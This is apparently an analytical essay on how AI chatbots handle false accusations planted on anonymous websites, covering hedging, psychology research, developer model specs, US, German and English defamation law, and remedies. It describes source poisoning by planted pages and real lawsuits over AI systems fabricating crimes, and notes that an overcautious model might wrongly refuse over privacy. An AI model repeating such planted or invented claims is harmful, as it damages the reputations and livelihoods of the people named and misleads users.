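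The formula covers only the choice between asserting a claim and saying nothing. Suppose a hedged answer does a share *x* of the harm of a flat assertion and a share *y* of the benefit. The threshold for giving it is *xh*/(*xh* + *yb*). If the hedge halves both, the threshold is still 98%. Hedging lowers the threshold only if it removes more of the harm than of the benefit. A very good hedge that left a tenth of the harm and four fifths of the benefit would lower it to 86%, still far more certainty than three anonymous websites can provide.

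### Five answers about Marrowfield

Suppose the model finds three websites with no named author claiming that a particular court convicted Marrowfield of fraud last year. The court's online register has no such case. The model also finds his entry in a trade directory, and it estimates a 1% chance that he was convicted. It could respond in five ways.

| Response | "Was Tobin Marrowfield convicted of fraud?" | "Who is Tobin Marrowfield?" |
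|---|---|---|
| Assert | "Yes. He was convicted of fraud last year." | "He is a floor layer with a fraud conviction." |
| Attribute to sources | "According to three websites, he was convicted of fraud last year." | "He is a floor layer who, according to several websites, has a fraud conviction." |
| Report as unverified | "I couldn't verify this. Three anonymous websites claim it, but the court they name lists no such case." | "He is a floor layer. Some websites make unverified claims that he was convicted of fraud." |
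| Refute | "No. He has never been convicted of fraud." | "He is a floor layer. He has never been convicted of fraud." |
| Leave out the allegation | "He is a floor layer listed in a trade directory." | "He is a floor layer listed in a trade directory." |

### When the customer names the accusation

If the conviction is only 1% likely to be real, the chatbot shouldn't state it as fact, and attributing it to three websites is only slightly better. Each word of the attributed answer is accurate, but the customer will reasonably assume that the chatbot wouldn't mention websites it had no reason to trust. Perplexity's answers about Fred Brazeal, an invented person, had this fault, and Sissons concluded that in them "citation functioned as validation".

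Attribution works when the reader can judge the source, which is nearly impossible when an answer cites only "several websites". The sentence "The securities regulator accused him of fraud" identifies the accuser and leaves open the possibility that a court rejected the accusation.

The unverified answer is better because it gives a reason for the doubt, but its wording may matter too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. If this carries over to accusations, "I couldn't verify this" should protect Marrowfield better than "it is unclear whether".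 However, the study didn't test claims that could damage someone's reputation, or measure what people thought of anyone.

A customer may also keep suspecting Marrowfield after learning that the accusation has no support. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but a later one corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The effect shrank when the messages offered another cause, such as arson.

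That suggests explaining why the accusation is online. The model usually can't tell who planted the pages, and guessing would risk a second false accusation, perhaps against a rival floor layer. But it can point out, if true, that the three sites share the same wording or that the court they name has no such case.

The evidence is mixed on whether a false claim still harms someone's reputation after it is corrected. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found that people who accepted an immediate correction of a damaging claim about a political candidate still thought less of the candidate. In *Do False Allegations Persist?*, Ecker and Rodricks (2020) found no such lasting effect on people's stated impressions. A clear correction probably undoes most of the damage and perhaps all of it. Either way, this customer has already heard the accusation, so explaining why it is weak is likely to help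 Marrowfield.

Refutation would help Marrowfield most, and the model estimates a 99% chance that he has no conviction. But "never" covers every court and every year, and the model has checked only one register. If he had been convicted in another county, the customer would hire him because of a denial the model had no basis for. A narrower denial avoids this: "I found no good evidence that he was. Three anonymous websites claim it, but the court they name has no such case. I haven't checked other courts, so it's worth calling a couple of his recent customers before you pay a deposit."

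Even with this answer, some customers will see the word "fraud" and hire somebody else. Leaving the allegation out wouldn't prevent that, because the customer asked about it. A reply about a trade directory would sound evasive, and a suspicious customer might take it as a yes.

If the court's own records showed the conviction, the model had matched them to this Marrowfield, and no appeal had reversed it, the model should simply answer yes and name the court and the date. Hedging a well-documented conviction would mislead the customer and help the fraudster.

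The right wording depends on the claim. An early report of a death may be true but unconfirmed, so the answer should include a time, as in "As of 3 p.m., no relative or official has confirmed this," because that could change by the next morning. If a model couldn't find a recording of a quotation, it should state where the words first appeared, because readers can't tell from "she reportedly said" whether the source was a newspaper or an anonymous account.

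### When somebody only asks who he is

Someone who asks "Who is Tobin Marrowfield?" may never have heard the accusation, so a hedged answer could introduce it. Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues tested the effect of innuendo on readers in *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981). People read newspaper headlines about strangers and rated their impressions of each stranger. Some headlines made an incriminating claim, such as a link with the Mafia. Others phrased the claim as a question, denied it, or reported something neutral.

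Headlines that asked a question damaged readers' impressions of the person almost as much as headlines that made an assertion. Denials did less damage, but readers still thought worse of the person than they did after a neutral headline. It made little difference whether the headline supposedly came from a respected newspaper or a supermarket tabloid.

A headline is a single line without an explanation, so the study probably overstates the harm that a full, reasoned answer would do. Its headlines are more like an AI summary that somebody reads in two seconds, or the single clause about fraud in the table's attributed answer. The refutation resembles the study's denials, and few people would be reassured by an unprompted statement that their floor layer has never been convicted of fraud. The unverified answer about "some websites" resembles the question headlines.

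Leaving the allegation out is therefore the best of the five here. When the probability is 1% and *h* is fifty times *b*, a hedged mention is better than omitting it only if *x* is less than about 1/5,000 of *y*, and no hedge is likely to come close to that.

An answer should omit accusations that lack good evidence, with some exceptions. The fabricated video about James Talarico became news itself, so an answer about his Senate campaign could reasonably describe it, provided the same sentence identifies it as false. The rule doesn't cover proven wrongdoing, so a description of a well-known politician should include their proven corruption.

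"Can I trust Tobin Marrowfield with a deposit?" is harder to answer, because it doesn't mention fraud but a real conviction would matter a great deal. The model should run the same check as for a direct question. If it finds only the three websites, it can describe what it knows about his business and suggest the precautions above. The customer may come across the pages later without having been warned that they are unsupported, but most people who ask this question will probably never see them, and those who do can ask again.

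### Where to put the doubt

A good caveat can come too late in an answer. In the NPR test, Meta AI was asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there in 2025. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, then said, "Here's what's been reported." A caution appeared in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and again at the end.

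*Le Point* never published the story. A network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI warned only that it couldn't find official confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays. Even a reader who reached the sixth paragraph would have thought that a respected magazine had published the story.

Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted that they excuse a company if a reader has to "scroll through seven things repeating disinformation" first. A longer answer may make this worse. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. Five paragraphs about Marrowfield's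 supposed trial could make the fraud claim more believable before the reader reaches the caveat.

An answer should express doubt in its first sentence, partly because people may share only that sentence. A customer might paste the top of an answer into a neighbourhood group chat and leave out a caveat in the sixth paragraph.

ChatGPT did better in the same test when asked about the supposed petition against Taiwan's president. According to its answer, the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and nobody had publicly audited the petition. This is more useful to readers than a general warning that the figures may be inaccurate, because they learn what is wrong with the evidence.

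### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On this ranking, a hedged false accusation is worse than no answer. OpenAI doesn't specify how much worse, and a model needs some idea of that to choose between hedging and not answering.

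OpenAI says its models should express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does. The models should consider how uncertain they are and the potential consequences "to the user" of relying on a wrong answer. That test covers the customer's deposit but not Marrowfield's livelihood. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI does list sharing inaccurate, damaging information about a person as an error to avoid. The rule on uncertainty should also take into account harm to the people an answer describes.

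Two of OpenAI's other rules support treating the two questions about Marrowfield differently. A model should omit an uncertain detail that isn't essential to the response, which favours leaving the accusation out of a general description. By default, it also shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, so omitting the accusation is hard to defend once the customer has asked about fraud.

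OpenAI's suggested wording would work less well for Marrowfield. One of its sample hedges is "If my sources are correct", but the customer needs to find out whether the sources are correct. In a worked example about a company takeover, the approved answer mentions "reports suggesting" a motive, then adds that neither company has confirmed it. This is reasonable for a takeover, but a model that answered the same way about Marrowfield would mention reports suggesting a conviction and add that no official had confirmed it, which is close to innuendo. OpenAI also lets a model put its qualifier at the end of a response, where Meta AI's qualifier did little good.

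The privacy rule could cause the opposite error. OpenAI forbids its models from providing private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, though the judgement depends partly on context. An overcautious model might treat a real fraud conviction as sensitive and refuse to help the customer.

The Spec also has a rule about untrusted web pages, but it covers hidden commands, and the planted pages about Marrowfield contain none. OpenAI's guidance in that version on reliable sources, uncertainty and untrusted data doesn't explain what to do when several pages agree because someone arranged it.

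According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This applies directly to leading questions such as "Why was Marrowfield convicted?" However, OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its deployed models did not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI also has a set of prompts for measuring how well models follow the Spec, but these focus on simple everyday situations, not adversarial ones.

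Anthropic's equivalent is a document called Claude's constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. That should help with one anonymous page about Marrowfield, but the constitution seems to contain no specific rule for ten such pages that support each other.

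An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that Claude is designed "to note when claims are disputed". But nobody has publicly disputed the accusation against Marrowfield, because hardly anybody knows about it. If he did post a denial, calling his conviction "disputed" would make an invented crime sound like a real controversy. Claude may also be uneven in its scepticism about sources. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared in Claude's answers more often when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded.

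Google has published less. In *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared developers and found no detailed behaviour specification for Gemini or for the Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba models it checked. Google's *Our approach* describes training Gemini to follow "a narrow set of policy guidelines" that limit what it should generate.

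Under one guideline in Google's *Policy guidelines*, Gemini should avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's "health, safety, or finances". The list doesn't include reputation, although a false report of a fraud conviction would soon harm Marrowfield's finances. The guideline sets a goal but doesn't explain how Gemini should weigh sources that agree with each other.

Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* also warns that Gemini may give inaccurate responses about people, and tells users to double-check them. Whatever its legal effect, this warning does little for Marrowfield, because a customer who double-checks by searching for his name will find the same three websites.

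## When is an AI company liable for repeating a false claim?

If the chatbot tells the customer that Tobin Marrowfield is a convicted fraudster, Marrowfield may lose the job and want to sue. Whoever planted the pages is the obvious defendant, but that person may be anonymous or have no money. The company that runs the chatbot is easier to find. His chances against the company depend on the country, the wording of the answer, and whether he had already warned the company that the claim was false.

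### What he would have to prove

American defamation law varies between states, mostly in detail. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists five elements for Delaware: a defamatory statement, publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. The statement must also be false, and the defendant must be at fault to some degree.

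A false claim counts as published once one person other than its subject reads it. The customer would therefore be enough, but Marrowfield can't create a case by asking the chatbot about himself. Because the customer's conversation was private, to prove publication Marrowfield would need the customer to testify or the company to hand over its logs.

Robby Starbuck, the activist suing Google in the Delaware case, has this problem on a larger scale. He alleges that Google's AI produced an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted this as possible because, at this stage, a Delaware judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. The admission is still poor evidence because it comes from the system that Starbuck says makes things up.

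Many states presume injury from certain statements, traditionally including accusations of serious crime and claims that damage people in their trade. Calling a floor layer a convicted fraudster fits both categories. Tennessee doesn't presume injury, though Adams notes that proof of emotional distress can be enough there.

Lost customers can be evidence that a false claim caused harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after a Google AI tool falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the company claims the tool fabricated the lawsuit and cited sources that didn't support it. The company is seeking more than $100 million. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. Reason's *Large Libel Models* reports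 that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline.

### Two standards of fault

A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts call this "actual malice", though it has nothing to do with spite. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Someone who has joined a public controversy counts as a public figure for statements connected with it.

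Marrowfield is a private person who hasn't joined any controversy, so in most states he has to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care.

In 1985 the US Supreme Court decided a case that resembles Marrowfield's. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting agency, had told five subscribers that a building contractor in Vermont had filed for bankruptcy. A former employee of the contractor had actually filed, and a teenager the agency paid to review court papers had confused the two. The Court let the contractor keep a $350,000 award, most of it punitive, without proof of actual malice. It reasoned that a confidential credit report was not a matter of public concern. An AI company would argue that a fraud conviction is a matter of public concern. If a court agreed, Marrowfield could still recover for harm he proved, but he would have to prove actual malice to get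 presumed or punitive damages.

### Repeating somebody else's lie

Under the republication rule, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it. Adding "according to" and the website's name doesn't change this, even if the website did make the claim. But bookshops, libraries and others who only deliver other people's words are liable only if they know or have reason to know that the material is defamatory.

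The law makes exceptions for people who repeat claims from certain kinds of source. Most states protect a fair and accurate report of an official proceeding, even if an allegation made in the proceeding turns out to be false. In Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits against Google and X, this exception would probably cover a report of the regulator's fraud accusation, but not of a court finding that never happened. Some states also protect a newspaper that reprints a story from a reputable news agency with no reason to doubt it. Neither exception covers repeating a claim from three anonymous websites.

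An AI system can repeat the accusation against Marrowfield in at least three ways:

| Form | Possible answer | Is Section 230 likely to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "One website states: 'Tobin Marrowfield was convicted of fraud last year.'" | Probably |
| Paraphrase | "He was convicted of fraud last year," with a link to the website | Open |
| Synthesis | "He is known for taking deposits and disappearing," although the website mentions only a conviction | Probably not |

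The republication rule would cover the first two, but the third is a new accusation. Section 230 could block some of these legal claims before a court considers fault.

### The dispute over Section 230

Section 230, a US statute from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect a service that is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

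Section 230 gives very strong immunity to services that qualify. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared and he received death threats. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that Section 230 protected AOL even after his complaint.

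An AI company is safest from liability when its product quotes a source directly. A Google search result once displayed the words "indecency with a child" just before Colin O'Kroley's name. The words came from an unrelated case next to his in a list of court decisions. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the text came from another site and Google had only trimmed it automatically. That reasoning should also protect a company whose chatbot copies one sentence from a planted page and links to it.

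Paraphrase is much harder to classify. One argument for immunity is that the statute's definitions include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is arguably a digest. Another is that several courts have asked whether a service contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and an accurate paraphrase adds nothing false to the original. The argument against immunity is simply that the company's model wrote the sentence, not the website's author.

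*Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion between the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, presents Section 230 as offering no protection for AI-generated content. But they were discussing Starbuck, who alleges that Google's AI invented the claims about him. The argument against protection is very strong when the AI invents a claim, because nobody else provided the information, but it is weaker when the AI faithfully rewords a page somebody planted.

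A synthesis falls between the two, but nearer to invention. If no page describes Marrowfield taking deposits and disappearing, the model created the accusation, and the company can't point to anyone else who provided it. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) distinguish systems that only quote from those that retrieve pages and write from them, and conclude that immunity depends closely on such technical details.

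Courts have hardly begun to settle this question. In its motion against Starbuck, Google argued about publication, malice and damages, not Section 230. The nearest ruling described in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) is *Bouck*, which concerned advertising on a social media platform. The judge let claims proceed on the theory that the platform's generative AI tools could make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content. The judge ruled on the allegations alone, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

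If the table is right, the law favors quoting the page with a link, even though this does Marrowfield almost as much damage as the other forms of answer, because readers may take the link as confirmation. Zeran's case suggests that the company would keep its immunity for the quotation even if Marrowfield complained and proved that the page was false.

### Does a disclaimer help?

If Section 230 doesn't apply, the company will probably cite its warning that AI makes mistakes. The warning may show that no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact, and may also show that the company took care.

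It worked at both points for OpenAI in the first known lawsuit over a chatbot's defamatory output. ChatGPT had summarized a real legal case for a journalist, Fred Riehl, and falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Nobody had planted the claim. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't proved fault, and he hadn't shown damages.

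The first ground depended heavily on the reader. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before and had received repeated warnings, according to the court's order in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2025). He didn't believe the claim and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Marrowfield's customer has no such experience and no legal document to compare with the answer.

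Google made a similar argument in Illinois against James Keene, the former FBI operative whom its AI Overviews allegedly described as serving a life sentence. In a January 2026 brief, it argued that because of the disclaimers, ordinary users wouldn't believe that Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Judge Thomas Durkin did not accept the argument at this stage. He set the disclaimer aside because the parties disagreed about whether one had appeared, according to his 14 September ruling, excerpted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026).

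Durkin also explained why an AI Overview differs from Riehl's chat. Riehl had asked a language model to produce work for him, whereas the people who saw the statements about Keene had typed "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google. An ordinary user who does that "is seeking factual information, not AI work product". Google's description of search as a route to "relevant and reliable information" counted against the company.

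The link to Wikipedia did not help Google either, although the linked article allegedly contradicted the Overview. Durkin reasoned that a citation makes a statement look like a summary of verifiable facts, so many users would see no reason to click. This reasoning would help Marrowfield even more, because a customer who did click would find a page that confirmed the lie.

Durkin allowed Keene's claim to proceed on three of the four Overviews. The fourth described him as convicted of drug trafficking, which was much closer to the truth than the others because Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, although a court later expunged the conviction.

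In Starbuck's case, Judge Adams also put off considering Google's disclaimers, because the complaint didn't mention them and it wasn't clear which ones each user had seen. Adams said Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. So even a customer who suspects the chatbot is wrong, but hires someone else to be safe, could count as a recipient of it.

I expect general disclaimers to protect AI companies less as more people rely on AI answers, because the same warning appears beside true and false statements and gives readers no reason to doubt a particular one. A specific hedge, such as pointing out that the court case can't be found, will lead a reasonable reader to conclude that the accusation is probably baseless. Adding only "reportedly" doesn't do this, and it carries little weight under the republication rule.

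### Reliance on sources

Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that releasing a product known to make errors was negligent in itself. The court rejected that argument because it would have made OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

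A later plaintiff like Marrowfield would have to name a precaution that the company should have taken, such as removing copies before the model reads them or searching the register of the court named in the planted pages. An expert could testify that a careful company would do both before calling a private person a criminal. The company would reply that removing copies also loses some true reports, and that laboratory tests don't establish an industry standard.

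A company that relied on good sources should have a solid defence to negligence. If the Associated Press wrongly reported a conviction and the chatbot repeated it, Marrowfield would struggle to show carelessness, for the same reason that some states protect newspapers that reprint news agency stories. The hard cases involve sources that only appear reputable, such as a cloned news site. A company that checked the web address and was still deceived has a much better argument than one whose system relied on the logo.

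The Supreme Court held in 1968 that a publisher sued by a public figure is reckless if it had serious doubts about the story, and that relying on an unverified anonymous phone call could be evidence of such doubts. An anonymous website is the modern equivalent. But the test is harder to apply to an AI company than to a newspaper, because an editor decides whether to print what the caller said, while nobody at the AI company reads the website before the model answers.

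According to Adams, a plaintiff suing an organisation has to "bring home" the malice to the people responsible for the publication. A model may write "I couldn't verify this" and then repeat the accusation, but courts have yet to decide whether a model's apparent doubt counts as a person's doubt. Until somebody complains about a poisoned answer that defames a politician, there may be no one at the company with the state of mind that malice requires.

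### After a complaint

A complaint can make someone at the company aware that its AI is repeating false claims. Starbuck first raised false statements by Google's AI in 2023. He then wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in his lawsuit date from 14 August or later. They include claims that he had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true.

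Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. If the right people at Google received the letters, knew the statements were false and did nothing while the AI kept repeating them, a jury could find actual malice. None of this has been proven, and the letters weren't before the court. The judge also thought it relevant that the AI had allegedly fabricated its sources, since courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of malice.

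Keene, too, must prove actual malice, because he is a limited public figure. He alleges that he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised each time, blaming an AI error. Bot Mutiny describes his amended complaint of 14 October 2026, which adds statements from June to September 2026. One repeated the claim about a life sentence, but others were new, including a description of him as a "successful drug/gun dealer".

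The new statements show the limits of notice when a model invents claims or misreads sources. A company that knows its AI has wrongly called a man a murderer doesn't necessarily know that the AI will also call him a gun dealer. Planted claims are more predictable. Once Marrowfield has identified the three websites, the company knows where the accusation comes from and can stop its system from relying on those sites. If the chatbot still cites them a month later, the company would have a weak argument that it couldn't have known.

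A complaint about a planted claim is harder to judge. Google could confirm Keene's complaint by opening the Wikipedia article it had cited. Marrowfield's complaint contradicts the cited pages, and a real fraudster would send the same letter. A denial alone shows only that the claim is disputed. If Marrowfield also pointed out the missing court case, the company would have something to check, and refusing to look would be closer to reckless.

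### Google's own words in Munich

The Regional Court of Munich has gone further than any of the American courts. In a decision reported in June 2026, it issued an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating false claims linking two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that Google's AI Overviews had confused the publishers with other companies. A Google summary also confused the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with someone else.

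German courts had treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they list, because they help people find content published by others. The Munich court held Google directly responsible. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the court reasoned that Google's AI Overviews made "independent, new, and substantive statements". One Overview described a publisher as "known" for shady practices, organized the supposed evidence in its own way and added advice for users. None of the linked pages made the accusation.

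Google replied that users know AI can be unreliable and can check the links. The court answered that a self-contained statement is still Google's even if a reader could research further, and that Google was undermining its own product by calling it untrustworthy. The court added that if Google were right, nobody would be liable, because the publishers couldn't sue the linked sites, which had never accused them.

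The publishers had first sent Google a warning letter. Google did not correct the information, according to a report by ASIS International, an association for security professionals. The court ordered Google to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said in June that it planned to appeal. Because this is an interim injunction, an appeal under German procedure goes to the Higher Regional Court in Munich and can't continue to the Federal Court of Justice. A full trial could still follow.

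The Hamburg Regional Court had already taken a similar view in September 2025, when it issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Grok had posted the claim from its own account on X, and the court held xAI responsible for it.

An injunction may suit Marrowfield better than an American lawsuit, although it doesn't pay for lost work. He would mainly want the chatbot to stop repeating the claim, and he could ask a German court to order this without proving that anyone at the company had been careless. Data protection law offers Europeans another route, which the next section covers.

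English law also helps claimants by making the defendant prove that a defamatory statement is true, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to prove that it is false. It treats repeating an allegation much like making it. But since 2013 claimants have had to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A summary shown to everybody who searched for Marrowfield's name would probably meet that test, but one conversation with one customer might not. An English judge held in 2009 that Google wasn't the publisher of automatically generated search snippets. An AI company would argue that its summary is like a snippet, and the claimant would cite the reasoning from Munich.

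### No ruling on poisoned sources

No court seems to have decided a case in which someone planted the false pages. The Volokh Conspiracy counted Grybniak's two lawsuits as only the eighth and ninth AI defamation cases in American courts by June 2026, and the errors it describes are inventions, confusions and exaggerations.

| Case | Origin of the falsehood | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Invented | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
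| Starbuck v. Google | Allegedly invented, with invented sources | Motion to dismiss denied in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Allegedly missing from the cited article | Partly allowed in September 2026, complaint amended in October |
| Wolf River v. Google | Allegedly invented | In state court since January 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and X | Allegedly exaggerated from real records | Filed by June 2026 |
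| Munich publishers v. Google | Confused with other companies | Interim injunction, with an appeal planned |

After Starbuck sued Google, a company spokesperson said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That argument has no force when a stranger just types a name and "net worth", though it has some when a plaintiff has spent hours questioning a chatbot.

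The existing rulings would only partly apply to Marrowfield's case. The Munich court stressed that Google could have found the error by comparing its Overview with the linked pages, but a planted claim would match those pages. The gap in the law is also smaller, because somebody wrote the accusation and Marrowfield could in theory sue them. The court's other reason, that a self-contained answer is the company's own statement, would still apply.

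In the United States, a company probably has a stronger Section 230 defence when its AI repeats a planted claim than when it invents a conviction, because another person provided the planted information. Its position on negligence is probably about the same in both cases. Whether it took reasonable care in repeating a planted claim depends on how easily it could have recognised the page as unreliable. The company may also present itself as a victim of the attacker, as DuckDuckGo did after the rabies hoax. That description is fair for the first attack, but it becomes less convincing the longer the method has been publicly known.

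### Checking or keeping quiet

A company can avoid liability for falsely reporting that someone was convicted by checking the claim or, more cheaply, by never mentioning convictions. Nobody in these cases sued because a chatbot left out an accusation, and a customer who lost a deposit to a real fraudster would find it very hard to sue on that basis.

The earlier formula for asserting an accusation can show how liability changes a company's choice. Recall that *h* is the harm of a false accusation and *b* the benefit of a true one. Let *u* be the share of *h* that the company expects to pay, and *v* the share of *b* that it gains, for instance because satisfied users return. If it considers only its own interests, it will assert an accusation when the probability of truth is greater than

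*uh*/(*uh* + *vb*)

Suppose again that *h* is fifty times *b*, so the right threshold is about 98%, and that the company gains 1% of the benefit.

| Share of the harm the company pays | Certainty it would require |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 100% | 99.98% |

A company with complete immunity has no financial reason to care whether the accusation is true. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would suppress many accusations that are well enough supported to repeat. The best result comes when the share of the harm it pays for, *u*, is about equal to the share of the benefit it receives. Nobody knows the real shares, but *u* is probably very small now. Most victims never find out, few can afford to sue, and as of October 2025 no American court had awarded damages over a chatbot's defamation, according to PPC Land. Starbuck did settle a separate case against Meta.

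A fault standard reduces the pressure to keep quiet, because a company that checks carefully doesn't have to pay for every mistake. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, praises the Walters decision on these grounds, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what chatbots tell them. The argument is weakest on warnings, because they cost almost nothing and a court that gives them much weight lets a company protect itself without checking anything. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific technical improvements instead.

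The judges in Zeran's case warned that making a service liable after notice would give it a reason to remove anything that drew a complaint, whether or not it was defamatory. The clients of Eliminalia, the firm that hid people's convictions, would have benefited from such a rule. A politician with a real conviction could complain to every AI company and expect their lawyers to have the conviction left out of answers.

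So notice should require a company to check the claim rather than delete it. The protection for fair and accurate reports already lets companies safely mention real convictions, provided their systems find the court's record and describe it correctly. Courts could also treat a documented search of the relevant records as strong evidence of reasonable care. Marrowfield would benefit because the search would show that the case was invented, and a customer of a real fraudster would still get the warning.

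## How can a false answer be corrected?

Suppose the customer sends Tobin Marrowfield a screenshot of the chatbot's false answer. He would probably rather have it fixed than spend years in court. Before complaining, he should save the exact question, the answer, the date and the address of every cited page, because he may get a different answer when he asks the same question himself. The publishers who won an injunction against Google in Munich had saved AI Overviews from 20 and 26 January 2026.

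### Reporting the answer

According to the Munich judgment, LG München I (2026), the publishers' lawyer sent Google a warning letter on 2 February and emailed a copy. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. The publishers said that a search on 10 February still produced a summary with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

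Google's Overviews later dropped the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. That is a good correction for a mix-up, but the court still granted the injunction because Google hadn't promised to pay a penalty if the old claims came back and, by its own account, nobody could rule that out. The order prohibits specific claims, so it should still apply if a differently worded search brings them back. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

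Other people have had mixed results. The false summary about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal. James Keene alleges that Google's falsehoods about him continued after he complained. Ed Hope, a doctor, said there was no clear way to correct the career-damaging claims an AI Overview made up about him, according to Search Engine Land's *Doctor*.

Marrowfield would have to complain separately to every company whose chatbot repeats the claim, and the planted pages would stay online even after the answers were corrected. Customers can sometimes get a better answer themselves. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually improves its response. But this helps only in that conversation, and a customer who doesn't already doubt the answer has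 no reason to try it.

### Removing or demoting the pages

Google points out that only a website's owner can remove content from the web entirely. The person with the grudge presumably owns the three sites that accuse Marrowfield, so Marrowfield's next option is to ask search engines to stop listing them.

Under Google's *Remove content about you on exploitative sites*, people can use a form to report a page about them if the site requires payment to take the content down and isn't a business review site. Nobody has asked Marrowfield for money, so he doesn't qualify and would have to make a legal request under his country's laws.

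Google reviews only the addresses submitted through this form, so a copy at a new address needs a new request. Search Engine Journal warns in *How to remove negative content from Google before AI answers cite it* that people celebrate an article's removal while a dozen syndicated copies keep circulating, and that AI answers often draw on those copies. Even after Google stops listing a page, a chatbot can still find it through another search engine.

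In 2021 Google extended its protections from individual pages to searches for a person's name. The New York Times had reported on slander sites, which publish accusations against private people, and on the relentless harassment their victims faced. Since 2018 Google had let people request the removal of pages from sites that charged for removals, and had ranked those sites lower. Google's *Improving Search to better protect people from harassment* acknowledges that this didn't work well enough in extreme cases. Under the new policy, one removal request automatically triggers ranking protections against similar low-quality sites in searches for that person's name. Google based the policy on its approach to sexual images published without consent.

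Search Engine Land's *Google demotes libelous content in search through its predatory sites algorithms* reports that Google lowers the ranking of predatory sites to protect people it calls "known victims", who no longer have to find and report every copy. Because AI Overviews depend on Search ranking, this should also make those sites less likely to influence them. Google reported a meaningful improvement but published no figures.

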